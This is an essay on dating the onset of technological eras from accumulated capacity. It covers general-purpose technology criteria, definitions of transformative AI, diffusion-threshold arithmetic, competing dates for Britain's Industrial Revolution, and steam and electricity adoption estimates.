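# When a technological era begins: dating general-purpose transitions from accumulated capacity

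## What does it mean to say that a technological era has begun?

Historians and economists often divide the past few centuries into eras named after a technology, such as the age of steam, the age of electricity, and the age of the computer. Researchers infer the boundaries between these eras, usually by tracking something that accumulates, such as the horsepower installed in factories or the number of computers in use, and choosing a level or a bend in the curve that they take to mark the start. The stock built up by a given date is the technology's accumulated capacity. The chosen start date is the onset of the era, and the years before it, when capacity grows but the wider economy hardly changes, are a precursor period.

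Forecasters now apply the same methods to artificial intelligence (AI), tracking quantities such as the computing power used to train a model. They disagree about whether the present belongs to a precursor period, the early part of a transition or the transition itself. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from using different rules for what counts as a start. Two people with the same data and different rules will give different dates without either being mistaken.

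### General-purpose technologies

The few technologies that have eras named after them are typically general-purpose technologies, a term the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced in the 1990s. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) sets out their three criteria: the technology spreads to most sectors, keeps improving (so that its users' costs keep falling), and makes it easier to invent and produce other things. Steam, electricity, the internal combustion engine and information technology are the usual examples.

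All three criteria come in degrees, and most technologies meet each of them to some extent. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey therefore argue in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that a technology starts out crude and narrow and becomes general-purpose by a continuous process, with "no clear point in time" at which it crosses over. The electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did in 1990, but one can argue about when it crossed over and which invention was critical.

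Economists also dispute whether effects on the whole economy belong in the definition. Bekar and his co-authors leave them out. They define a general-purpose technology by six technical traits, including a wide array of applications and the absence of close substitutes, and treat faster productivity growth as a possible consequence. In their account, a new general-purpose technology can sustain growth without causing either a slump or a surge. If they are right, an observer who waits for a jump in output could miss an era entirely. But Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, reject the trait about substitutes because gas and electricity companies competed hard for the household market in the 1930s. That criterion might exclude electricity, so it is probably wrong.

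### Transformative AI

The other relevant term, transformative AI, is defined by its consequences. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it as AI that sets off a change in civilisation at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was explaining a grant-maker's priorities and wanted a term that left aside whether machines think or feel as people do. A system that lacked many human abilities could still qualify if, for example, it were good enough at scientific research to cause a change that large.

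Since this leaves a great deal to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

- It could be capable of doing, unaided, all the necessary work of human scientists in developing some other technology that people ultimately credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could be capable of performing, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
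- An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver.

As he noted, neither definition strictly implies the other, and the difference matters for dating an era. The test about jobs concerns what a system can do, while the rough definition concerns what happens to the world, so AI could pass the test years before the economy had changed much. The test about science mixes the two, since nobody can know until long afterwards which technology will get the credit.

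Readers easily underestimate how large a change the definition requires. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker, later explained that most people who encountered it misunderstood it, and charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history to show why. On these measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than any change around the Black Death, the two world wars, or the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. Electricity, one of the clearest examples of a general-purpose technology, would not meet the definition on its own.

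Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, addressed this mismatch by dividing "transformative" into three levels. All three involve practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo. Narrowly transformative AI could bring such change to one domain, as nuclear weapons did to warfare. Transformative AI could bring it to most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI could also shift the measures of human progress as sharply as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did, and only this level matches Karnofsky's term.

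They included "potential" in the definition of every level because nobody can be certain beforehand how a given system will affect society. They also did not assume that AI would reach the levels in order. Nuclear weapons changed warfare without leading directly to anything broader, and a radical change might arrive without a smaller one to warn of it. Whether a transition has a precursor period has to be determined case by case.

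### Four start dates for one technology

Suppose everyone agrees that electricity had an era in the United States. The history that Jovanovic and Rousseau give offers at least four dates for its beginning:

| Kind of date | Event | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Thomas Edison's incandescent bulb | 1879 |
| First usable product | Large central power station at Pearl Street, New York | 1882 |
| Chosen level of adoption | About 1% of horsepower in the median manufacturing industry | 1894 |
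| Visible effect on total output | Productivity measures begin to rise | after 1915 |

The first and last of these four dates are at least thirty-six years apart, and each correctly marks a different milestone. The four can also come in a different order. Large mainframe computers were at work by 1952, when they predicted the winner of the presidential election, yet Jovanovic and Rousseau start the computing era in 1971. Intel released its first microprocessor that year, and by their figures computing also reached the same level of adoption then. The invention and the adoption threshold therefore coincided, about two decades after the first useful machines.

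Historians of technology have tended to favour the early dates. Edgerton (1999), in *From innovation to use*, complained that most English-language work in the field studies innovation and confuses it with technology in use. Inventions are easier to date than use, though dating them is often harder than it looks. Hybrid corn, maize grown from seed that breeders produce by crossing inbred lines, is far too specialised to have an era of its own, but it is a good example because its records are unusually complete. In *Hybrid Corn*, the economist Zvi Griliches (1957) traced the idea of crossing pure inbred lines to 1908 and the double cross, which made the seed practical to produce, to 1918. Either could be considered the date of invention. By 1935, Iowa farmers had planted only 6 percent of their corn acreage with hybrids.

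Discussions of AI sometimes use a fifth kind of date. Open Philanthropy distinguishes when an outcome becomes "locked in" from when it arrives, and suggests that the industrial revolution's eventual impact may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, though most of it came later. No statistical series records when a change becomes inevitable, so a date of this kind has to rest on an argument about what would have happened otherwise.

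### What a dating rule needs

A dating rule lets other people check the choice of start date. It needs a measured series, a threshold or break in that series, and a reason to think that something changes at that point.

In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) dated the arrival of hybrid corn in each area to when hybrid seed reached 10 percent of the area's corn acreage. He chose this threshold to mark when superior hybrids became available in commercial quantities, which happened at different times in different places because breeders had to develop suitable strains for each locality. He then checked these dates against field trials that showed when hybrids first outyielded ordinary corn by a substantial margin. The two sets of dates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean that both put the areas in exactly the same order. This is strong evidence for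 using the share of acreage, but weaker evidence for the 10 percent threshold, since 5 or 15 percent might have put the areas in nearly the same order.

People who date the start of an era often leave out their reason for choosing that date. In *Notes on the Take-Off*, Kuznets (1963) complained that the economist W. W. Rostow, whose scheme of stages has economies "take off" into modern growth, had not explained how modern growth differs from the older kinds. Without that explanation, a take-off date could mark a change in how an economy works or just a couple of good decades. Jovanovic and Rousseau acknowledge the same weakness in their one-percent rule, which they use as a common standard for comparing two eras while doubting that one percent is the "right" figure.

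The choice of series also matters because stocks, flows and shares behave differently. A stock is what exists at a date, such as all the horsepower installed in factories. A flow is what people add or produce in a year. A share is either of these divided by some total, and it can fall while the stock is still rising if a rival technology grows faster. Suppose an economy replaces 5 percent of its capital each year and a new technology suddenly takes 20 percent of that spending. After one year it has 20 percent of the flow but only 1 percent of the stock, so an analyst looking at the flow might conclude that an era has begun when one looking at the stock might not.

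The denominator of a share matters just as much. Jovanovic and Rousseau measure electricity as a share of manufacturing horsepower, which it could in principle supply entirely. They measure computing as a share of the whole capital stock, which includes every other kind of fixed asset and could never consist of computers alone. A one percent share may therefore not represent the same progress in both cases.

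### How far the threshold alone can move the date

The share of possible users who have adopted a technology, plotted over time, is its diffusion curve. It usually looks like a stretched S: slow at first, fastest around the middle, slow again near the top. The logistic function that Griliches fitted to corn is the standard way to describe it:

P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here P is the share at time t, K is the ceiling that adoption finally reaches, b sets the speed and a places the curve on the calendar. Rearranging gives a straight line:

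ln(P / (K − P)) = a + bt

The left-hand side goes up by b every year, so the time between any two levels of adoption is the difference between their values on the left, divided by b.

A hypothetical technology's adoption follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent and a growth parameter of 0.15 a year. The log-odds of adoption, ln(p/(1 − p)), are −4.60 at 1 percent adoption, −2.20 at 10 percent and zero at 50 percent. Going from 1 to 10 percent takes 2.40 / 0.15, or 16 years, and going from 10 to 50 percent takes 2.20 / 0.15, or about 15 more. If adoption reached 1 percent in 1900, three historians who agreed on every figure could date the onset to 1900, 1916 and 1931 because they chose thresholds of 1, 10 and 50 percent.

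The choice of threshold matters less when a technology spreads quickly. Hybrid corn in Iowa went from 6 percent of acreage in 1935 to 90 percent in 1940, which implies a growth parameter of about 1. At that rate, adoption rises from 1 to 50 percent in less than five years, so thresholds in that range give start dates less than five years apart. The choice matters most for technologies that spread over generations, which include most of those with eras named after them.

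Real curves are also less regular than this one. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) assembled data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries over two centuries. They found that the logistic pattern fails when the measure includes how intensively adopters use a technology as well as how many have it. Griliches treated the curve as a summary, little more than a sophisticated average. When fitting it, he excluded observations below 5 percent of the ceiling, a range that would include a 1 percent threshold, and those above 95 percent, because both were liable to very large percentage errors.

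### Dating in hindsight and dating in advance

Griliches also had the advantage of studying adoption late, because his method for estimating the ceiling works only when most of the curve is already there. He tried different values until the plotted points fell roughly on a straight line. Early on, the ceiling barely affects growth. On a logistic curve the yearly growth rate is b(1 − P/K), so at 1 percent adoption a technology that will stall at 20 percent grows at 0.95b and one that will reach everybody grows at 0.99b. No real data set from a technology's first years would separate the two. Even for corn the ceilings varied widely, from nearly all the acreage in most of the Corn Belt to between 30 and 60 percent in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota.

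Knowing more about the technology helps only up to a point. Cave and colleagues observe that a general-purpose technology tends to look narrow and specialised at first, and they caution against assuming that the next one will follow the same order of events as past cases. Bekar and colleagues note that observers saw the potential of biotechnology and nanotechnology from near the start but were surprised by the spread of computers and the internet. Hydrogen fuel cells had much of the potential to be a general-purpose technology, but engineers had not made them efficient enough for wide use.

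People sometimes predict a technological transition correctly. In March 1925 Henry A. Wallace wrote in a farm paper that nobody yet had inbred seed for sale, but that he was certain the revolution in corn would come "within 10 or 15 years". Hybrids made up 6 percent of Iowa's corn ten years later and 90 percent after fifteen. Wallace had no adoption data to extrapolate from, but he knew the state of the research. He also helped bring about what he had predicted, by founding the first company devoted entirely to hybrid seed in 1926. Historians are also more likely to quote his prediction than the failed ones that must have filled the same papers.

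A rule for dating the start of an era, whether of steam or AI, should pick out a real change rather than just a round number on a smooth curve. People should also have been able to apply it at the time, with the figures then available. The 10 percent rule for corn does reasonably well on both criteria. A rule based on productivity may do well on the first but badly on the second. In 2005, Jovanovic and Rousseau thought that computers were only then showing up in the productivity figures, more than thirty years after the date they had chosen for the era's start.

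## When did the Industrial Revolution begin, and what came before it?

Historians usually date the start of Britain's Industrial Revolution to about 1760. Economists who later reconstructed the country's output, wages and employment have put the start at 1600 in some series and after 1800 in others. Britain is a good case for judging rules for dating such transitions because its records are unusually long.

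### The sudden break

The historian Arnold Toynbee popularised the term "Industrial Revolution" in lectures published in 1884, a year after his death. He began his account in 1760 and described a fairly abrupt change from a regulated economy of small workshops to one of competition and factories. T. S. Ashton kept the date in *The Industrial Revolution, 1760–1830* (1948), though he doubted the word "revolution" because he thought economic change was rarely sudden. Much of the case for 1760 rested on inventions. Richard Arkwright patented the water frame and James Watt his improved steam engine in 1769, and James Hargreaves patented the spinning jenny in 1770. The date is still a good one for invention, and patent counts support it. A later study by Richard Sullivan found a break in 1757, after which patenting grew by about 3.6 percent a year instead of 0.5.

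W. W. Rostow set explicit criteria for the sudden break, which he called "take-off." By his criteria, an economy takes off when productive investment rises from 5 percent or less of national income to more than 10 percent, one or more manufacturing industries grow very fast, and institutions emerge that can sustain the growth. He dated Britain's take-off to 1783–1802.

Rostow's investment threshold can be checked against the economic historian Charles Feinstein's estimates of the capital stock, which Tepper and Borowiecki (2015) use in *Accounting for breakout in Britain*. The stock grew by 0.63 percent a year between 1760 and 1780 and by 1.30 percent between 1780 and 1800, so its growth did speed up at about the right time. But the share of income that an economy invests, after replacing worn-out capital, equals the growth rate of its capital stock multiplied by the ratio of that stock to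 yearly income. For that share to reach 10 percent at 1.30 percent growth, Britain's capital would have had to be worth nearly eight years of income, which is implausibly high. Capital per worker did not grow quickly until 1830–60. Rostow was probably right that investment rose, but wrong that it crossed his threshold between 1780 and 1800.

### A slower revolution

In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published national statistics that seemed to confirm a sharp acceleration near the end of the eighteenth century. In the 1980s C. Knick Harley and Nicholas Crafts produced new estimates that showed a much smaller acceleration. Their main objection was to the weight given to cotton. Cotton output grew more than twentyfold between 1770 and 1815, while most industries grew by 40 to 200 percent, so an index of industrial output depends heavily on cotton's weight. Harley calculated that one earlier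 index had in effect given cotton a weight of 12 percent when it should have been 6.

Suppose cotton output rises 23-fold over those forty-five years and everything else doubles. Total output then grows by 2.7 percent a year if cotton has a weight of 6 percent, and by 3.4 percent a year if its weight is 12 percent.

Slower growth during the revolution also implies more growth before it. Statisticians know the size of the nineteenth-century economy fairly well and work backwards. If output per head grew by 1 percent a year between 1760 and 1830, it must have started at half its 1830 level. If it grew by 0.5 percent, it started at about 70 percent. By Crafts and Harley's estimates, Britain was already fairly rich in 1760, so its economy must have grown before then.

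Their estimates of total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour, capital and other inputs, show no obvious starting point. As Tepper and Borowiecki report them, productivity did not grow in 1760–80, then grew by 0.10 percent a year in 1780–1800, 0.35 percent in 1800–30 and 0.75 percent in 1830–60.

Some historians thought these averages hid the revolution. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson argued in 1992 that the figures missed innovation in poorly recorded industries, and that changes such as the growing use of women's and children's labour were revolutionary whatever happened to total output. Peter Temin pointed out that Britain exported a wide range of manufactures, which would be odd if only cotton and iron had improved. Crafts and Harley replied with a trade model in which a growing population and limited farmland produced those exports without widespread improvement,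 so Temin's evidence is weaker than it looks.

In *British Economic Growth and Development*, Broadberry (2022) describes a much longer series that he and his colleagues built from estimates of output. For farming, they multiplied acreage by yields, using the accounts of medieval manors, inventories of dead farmers' goods and later farm accounts. They added estimates for industry and services to get output per head from 1270, and used the Domesday survey to extend the comparison to 1086. Output per head grew by 0.13 percent a year from 1086 to 1700 and by 0.48 percent from 1700 to 1870.

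Output per head grew slightly more slowly in the first half of the nineteenth century than in the half-century after the Black Death, which makes it hard to date the Industrial Revolution by the fastest growth. But the earlier growth came from a falling population, which left the survivors with more land each. The economist Simon Kuznets reserved the term "modern economic growth" for periods when population and output per head rise together, as they did in Britain from some time after 1700. Broadberry also emphasises that Britain had fewer and milder periods of decline than other countries, and he attributes the Industrial Revolution more to this than to faster growth.

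Gradual growth is still compatible with an abrupt change of another kind. Tepper and Borowiecki calculated how fast Britain's population could have grown without lowering output per head:

maximum sustainable population growth = (g_A + b·g_k) / c + g_R

Here g_A is productivity growth, g_k is growth in capital per person, and g_R is growth in the effective supply of land, which includes coal because coal replaced firewood. Capital's share of national income is b and land's is c. Dividing by c means the same productivity growth supports more people as land's share of income falls.

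Their figures give a sustainable rate of about 0.6 percent a year for 1760–80, 2.8 percent for 1780–1800 and 13 percent for 1830–60. The British population never grew by much more than 1.4 percent a year, so from 1780–1800 onward population growth was too slow to use up all the gains. This supports a date close to Rostow's, though he did not give this reason for it.

### Separating productivity from plague

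Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, asked when productivity, as opposed to output per head, began to grow in England. They needed to separate better ways of producing things from the effects of plague, which raised wages simply by making workers scarce. In logarithms, the simplest version of their model is:

w = φ + a − αl

The real wage w rises with productivity a and falls with the amount of labour l, because more workers have to share the same land. α measures how steeply wages fall as the workforce grows, and the constant φ does not affect growth.

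They estimated α from the Black Death, assuming that the plague was unrelated to the state of the economy and outweighed everything else that affected wages and population at the time. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law passed in 1351 was meant to hold wages at their old level. Their estimate was 0.70, which means that a 1 percent smaller workforce raised wages by about 0.7 percent.

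Given α, productivity can be calculated from wages and population. England's population fell by half between 1300 and 1450 while wages rose, and then both trends reversed. By 1630 the population and real wage were almost exactly the same as in 1300. If productivity had grown over that period, the same number of workers would have earned more. Later in the seventeenth century, wages were higher than the earlier relationship would have predicted for a population of that size, which suggests that productivity had begun to rise.

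The full model adds capital and lets population respond to income. Bouscasse and colleagues allowed average productivity growth to change once at an unknown date between 1550 and 1800, and again in 1810, a date they fixed in advance to represent the Industrial Revolution. Their preferred estimates are zero growth before 1600, 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860.

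These results are less exact than they seem. The range of uncertainty around the estimate of zero growth includes 0.4 percent a decade, a rate derived from estimates of world population, so very slow medieval growth remains possible. In the simple model, the probability that the first break came before 1640 is only 59 percent, rising to 73 percent for a break before 1680. The richer versions favour 1600 more strongly. Still, the evidence does not quite exclude the older theory that growth began with the Glorious Revolution of 1688 because it strengthened Parliament and made property more secure.

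"Productivity" here also covers everything the model leaves out, including trade and institutions. If employers gradually lost the power to pay workers less than they produced, for example, this would appear in the model as productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues think any such change was too slow to make much difference.

### Why the later acceleration shrank

An earlier draft under the same title, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), estimated much faster productivity growth, at 4 percent a decade from 1600 and 18 percent a decade from 1810. It put productivity about 440 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500, compared with 95 percent in the published article. The abstract of another, undated version of *When Did Growth Begin?* has figures close to the published ones.

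| Version | Growth per decade after 1600 | Growth per decade in the industrial period |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 draft, main estimate | 4% | 18% |
| 2021 draft, with capital | 3% | 14% |
| Undated abstract | 3% | 6% |
| 2025 article, simple model | 4% | 19% |
| 2025 article, with capital | 3% | 16% |
| 2025 article, land's importance also falls | 2% | 5% |

The 2025 article still includes the simpler models, which give the old results, so readers can see where the difference came from. Adding capital lowers the later figure from 19 to 16 percent, and letting land become less important after 1760 lowers it to 5 percent.

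England's population grew by 10.4 percent a decade between 1740 and 1860. With α at 0.70, productivity would have had to grow by about 7 percent a decade to stop wages from falling. Wages rose, so in a model with a fixed α, productivity must have grown even faster. If α were half as large, productivity growth of about 3.5 percent a decade would be enough to keep wages steady.

Bouscasse and colleagues had good reason to let α, the effect of land on output, fall. Before steam power, most energy came from people, animals and firewood, all of which needed land to produce food or trees. Coal supplied about a tenth of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560 and more than nine tenths in 1850. Land rents also rose only modestly after 1760 while labour and capital grew enormously. Rents would probably have risen more if land had still been limiting production. From rents and capital, they estimated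 that α fell by roughly half by 1860.

The revision therefore reclassified much of the nineteenth-century change from "productivity" to "structural change", without finding that less had happened. Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that the label depends on how detailed the model is. Most people would call using coal and steam to escape dependence on land a technological revolution. The 2021 draft sided with Deane and Cole against Crafts and Harley, arguing that the Industrial Revolution really was revolutionary, but the published article drops that claim. The start in 1600 is more robust, since it held after changes to the wage series, the population series and the treatment of land.

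### Did the precursors cause what followed?

If productivity began to grow in 1600, the period from then until the late eighteenth century looks like a precursor to the Industrial Revolution. Historians have proposed several developments in this period as precursors, but the evidence that they caused the Industrial Revolution is much stronger for some than for others.

One early change was the movement of workers out of farming. Leigh Shaw-Taylor and his colleagues at Cambridge counted men's occupations in parish registers, wills and similar records. They found that farming's share of male workers fell from nearly two thirds in 1600 to a little over two fifths by about 1740. By then, roughly as many men made goods as farmed. If "industrial" refers to what people did for a living, England had already industrialised considerably before the first cotton mills.

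Many of these people worked at home in the countryside for merchants who sold their cloth or metalware in distant markets. In 1972 Franklin Mendels, who had studied linen-making in Flanders, named this system proto-industrialisation and called it the first phase of industrialisation. Often no second phase followed, although the name implies one. The Weald of Kent's large cloth industry dwindled, and rural Flanders was desperately poor in the 1840s.

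Proto-industry also lacked the productivity growth that distinguished the later period. Broadberry finds that much of the shift of labour into industry took place between 1522 and 1759, with no dramatic rise in output per industrial worker. That rise came later, with machinery. Proto-industry probably helped by training craftsmen who could later build and repair machines, but it does not lead to factories by itself.

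Jan de Vries proposed an "industrious revolution", in which households worked more in order to buy more goods. In one series, days worked per person fell sharply after the Black Death, returned to their old level by the early seventeenth century and then rose far above it. Other estimates show only modest changes. When Bouscasse and colleagues included the first series in their analysis, productivity growth still began in 1600, at 3 percent a decade and later 6 percent. So the industrious revolution, if it happened, was additional to productivity growth and does not explain it. It may have widened the market for manufactures, but working more days cannot sustain growth for centuries because the number of days in a year is fixed.

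Joel Mokyr proposes the growth of "useful knowledge" as the cause. He argues that scientists and engineers across Europe, inspired by Francis Bacon, took up a programme of solving practical problems by experiment. In Britain they met skilled craftsmen through bodies such as the Royal Society and the Lunar Society. This is a better candidate because knowledge accumulates and isn't used up when people apply it. But the movement was European, so it explains why a revolution became possible better than it explains why the revolution happened in Britain. For that, Mokyr relies on the craftsmen. Bouscasse and colleagues add that cultural theories like this one make it hard to say exactly when growth should have begun.

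Robert Allen offers a more specific link between the seventeenth century and the eighteenth. Expanding trade and the growth of London raised wages. London's demand for fuel also made firewood expensive, which encouraged coal mining. By the eighteenth century Britain had an unusual combination of high wages and cheap coal, so inventing machines that saved labour and burned coal paid better there than elsewhere. If Allen is right, the earlier growth helped cause the later revolution. Crafts has observed that Allen's account is compatible with Mokyr's, since Allen explains why people wanted the machines and Mokyr how they were able to invent them.

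### Growth that led to no revolution

Allen's account was possible only in hindsight. At the time, two centuries of slow growth would not have been good evidence that an industrial revolution was coming, because other societies had grown for long periods without industrializing. The historian Jack Goldstone calls such periods of growth "efflorescences". His examples include ancient Greece and Rome, Song China, the Islamic golden age and the Dutch golden age.

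Bouscasse and colleagues' model of England explains how such episodes can last so long. Higher income makes the population grow, and a larger population eventually pushes wages down, but the effect is weak. In the long run, steady productivity growth of μ per decade raises the logarithm of the wage by μ/(αγ), where γ measures how strongly population growth responds to income. In the version where days worked vary, α is 0.49 before industrialisation and γ is 0.09. Productivity growth of 3 percent a decade would then eventually double the real wage. If productivity stopped growing, wages would take more than a century to lose half their gain.

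In this version, England's productivity grew about 3 percent a decade between 1600 and 1760. If growth had stopped then, historians would probably describe the period as a golden age that faded, like the Dutch Republic's. Growth did nearly stop for a while. Tepper and Borowiecki estimate that productivity grew 0.31 percent a year in 1700–60 but only 0.04 percent a year in 1760–80. In 1780, twenty years after the traditional start of the Industrial Revolution, a well-informed economist could reasonably have concluded that a long expansion was over.

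The seventeenth century counts as a precursor only because of what happened later. Someone looking for a warning sign at the time would have needed to see that coal was freeing the economy from its dependence on land, which they could not have learned from total output and productivity alone.

### Which dates contradict each other

Most of the proposed dates answer different questions:

| Start | What began |
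|---|---|
| About 1600 | Sustained productivity growth, and the long fall in farming's share of workers |
| About 1650 | A new phase of growth in output per head |
| After 1700 | Output per head and population rising together |
| About 1760 | Faster invention, measured by patents |
| 1780–1800 | Growth fast enough to outpace any likely rise in population |
| About 1830 | Rapid growth in capital per worker |

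The first two dates could be consistent, because a growing population could have absorbed the productivity gains made between 1600 and 1650, leaving output per head unchanged. The Industrial Revolution can also be both slow and revolutionary, because the growth rate of output rose gradually while the economy crossed an important threshold. But Rostow's dating rule makes a claim about how much Britain invested that appears to be false.

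Historians also disagree about how much of the English workforce was in farming before the Industrial Revolution. Gregory Clark, using occupations stated in wills, estimates 59 percent in the 1650s, while Broadberry and his colleagues estimate 39 percent in 1700. Tepper and Borowiecki note that both could be right only if the economy had changed implausibly fast in between. They prefer Clark's figures because these fit better with what landowners received in rent. But rents are indirect evidence, and Shaw-Taylor's direct counts of occupations support an earlier move out of farming, so Clark's share is probably too high.

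Clark's work also conflicts with the 1600 start. In his productivity series, England is no more productive in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in method and partly to an error in the best-known version of his series, which created a false drop in the 1540s. Clark has since corrected the error, but the remaining result is hard to believe given how much farming alone had improved.

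Estimates of how rich England was in 1600 also conflict, though less obviously. According to Broadberry, output per head rose after the Black Death and stayed at its new level even as the population recovered. But Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that wages and population were back at their 1300 levels by about 1630, and in the series they use, so were days worked. Output per head should then have returned to its 1300 level too, unless workers were receiving a smaller share of income or the goods they bought had become relatively expensive. If neither happened, at least one of the two reconstructions is wrong about the centuries before 1600.

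## How is installed capacity used to date the eras of steam, electricity and computing?

Total output is an imprecise measure for dating a technology, because it reflects population, trade and farming as well as new machines. Economic historians have therefore also counted the machines. This works well for steam because engineers rated engines in horsepower, which allows direct comparison with water wheels and windmills.

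### Steam horsepower in Britain

John Kanefsky made the fullest estimates of British power sources for a doctoral thesis in the 1970s. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2004) accepts them as broadly accurate, although the records are sparse between 1800 and 1838 and after 1870.

| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water | Wind | Steam's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 | 6% |
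| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 15,000 | 21% |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | 20,000 | 47% |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 10,000 | 90% |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 5,000 | 98% |

James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam power did not match water power until about 1830. Linear interpolation between the dates in the table puts steam at 10 percent of all power in about 1771 and at 50 percent in about 1833. Steam had passed 1 percent before 1760, when British engines were of Thomas Newcomen's older type and mainly pumped water out of mines. Dating the age of steam from 1 percent of total power would therefore place its start before Watt's engine, the invention most people associate with it.

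The totals also don't show how unevenly industries took up steam. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles had almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services had almost none. A date based on when steam reached the typical sector, rather than the economy as a whole, could fall in the late nineteenth century.

The figure for 1800 is less reliable than it looks because it depends on tracing individual engines. In 1967 the historian John Harris suggested that 1,330 engines built by 1800 might be a conservative total. To find out, Kanefsky began collaborating with John Robey, who was already indexing engines individually. In *Explanation of the Database*, Kanefsky (2024) warns that the resulting list records when each engine was built but not how long it was used. The list includes any stationary engine that did useful work before the end of 1800, however briefly. A running total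 will therefore exceed the number of engines in use unless scrapped engines are subtracted.

*The Extent of Steam Power Diffusion in Britain, 1774–1800* (2023) used an updated version of the list to revise the estimate of steam horsepower in 1800 upwards. If the true figure were twice Kanefsky's original one, steam would have supplied 34 percent of power in 1800 instead of 21 percent, and would have reached a quarter in about 1787 instead of about 1805.

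### What steam added to growth

Horsepower figures show how much steam power Britain had, but not how much difference it made. Crafts estimated the difference with growth accounting, which splits the growth of output per worker into the parts that come from different kinds of capital and from productivity. Steam contributes in two ways:

steam's contribution = s·k + u·a

Here k is the growth of steam capital per worker and s is the share of national income that this capital earns. The second term covers improvements in the technology itself, where a is productivity growth in supplying steam power and u is spending on that power as a share of national income. For stationary engines, Crafts calculated this term from what the economy saved as steam power became cheaper.

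Between 1870 and 1910, stationary steam horsepower per worker in Britain grew by 3.9 percent a year, and the engines' share of national income was 2.2 percent. The extra engines therefore added 0.022 × 3.9, or about 0.09 percentage points a year, to growth. The yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 at 1900 prices. With 9.659 million horsepower in place by 1910, this saved Britain about £37.7 million a year, or 1.84 percent of national income. Spread over forty years, the saving added about 0.05 points a year to growth, bringing the total contribution of stationary engines to 0.14 percentage points a year.

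Crafts did similar calculations for railways and steamships. All the figures below are percentage points added to the yearly growth of output per worker.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | negligible | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
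| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam's contribution peaked between 81 and 101 years after Watt's patent. Crafts gives the gap as both "about 80 years" and "about a hundred years", which are the two ends of the peak period. Steam added almost nothing before 1830. Most historians date the end of the Industrial Revolution to about then, so by this measure the age of steam began at around the same time.

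Without railways there would be no peak in 1850–70, because stationary engines and steamships both contributed more after 1870 than before. Crafts treats the whole railway as steam technology because trains at first depended entirely on steam. But railway capital also includes track, bridges and stations, so this probably overstates steam's contribution. An earlier version of the paper, *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003), left out steamships and put the totals at 0.38 for 1850–70 and 0.21 for 1870–1910. The peak came in the same period, but the decline afterwards was much steeper.

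Early steam power contributed so little partly because it was expensive. A steam engine saves an economy only the difference between its cost and that of the next best source of power, which for decades was a cheap water wheel. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, against 5 pounds for the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century. According to *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power*, water remained the cheapest source throughout the century, but compound engines, which expand the same steam in more than one cylinder, made the difference trivial. Factory owners could then use steam to expand in places without a suitable river. How people reorganise their work also affects how far gains lag behind capacity, for electricity and computing as well as steam.

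A significant gap in Crafts's method is that it leaves out benefits that spread to people who did not pay for them. He argues that these spillovers were negligible before 1850 and probably larger afterwards, so including them would make steam's late timing even clearer. Although steam's measured contribution was small, Crafts found in a companion article, *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (2004), that technological change of all kinds, including improvements built into new equipment, explained the whole acceleration in output per worker.

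By the same accounting, information and communications technology contributed 0.68 points a year in the United States between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever did in Britain. Nearly 0.2 points of this come from using quality-adjusted prices for computers, which have no equivalent for steam engines. Without that adjustment, the contribution is only slightly above steam's highest, 0.41.

### The one-percent rule

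Jovanovic and Rousseau date an era in the United States from when the technology reaches one percent in the median sector to when its diffusion curve flattens. About half of all sectors must therefore reach one percent before an era starts, so a technology that only a few industries use heavily cannot start one. This fits the requirement that a general-purpose technology should spread widely.

For electricity, Jovanovic and Rousseau calculated the share of horsepower that came from electric motors in each of 15 manufacturing sectors. They ranked the sectors in each year, so the median is the eighth. Their figures were about ten years apart, so they drew a straight line between 1890 and 1900:

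onset = 1890 + 10 × (1 − s₁₈₉₀) / (s₁₉₀₀ − s₁₈₉₀)

The two values of s are the median shares in percent. The answer was 1894, so the median share had completed four tenths of its rise over the decade when it reached one percent. For example, if it started at 0.1 percent, it must have ended at 2.35 percent.

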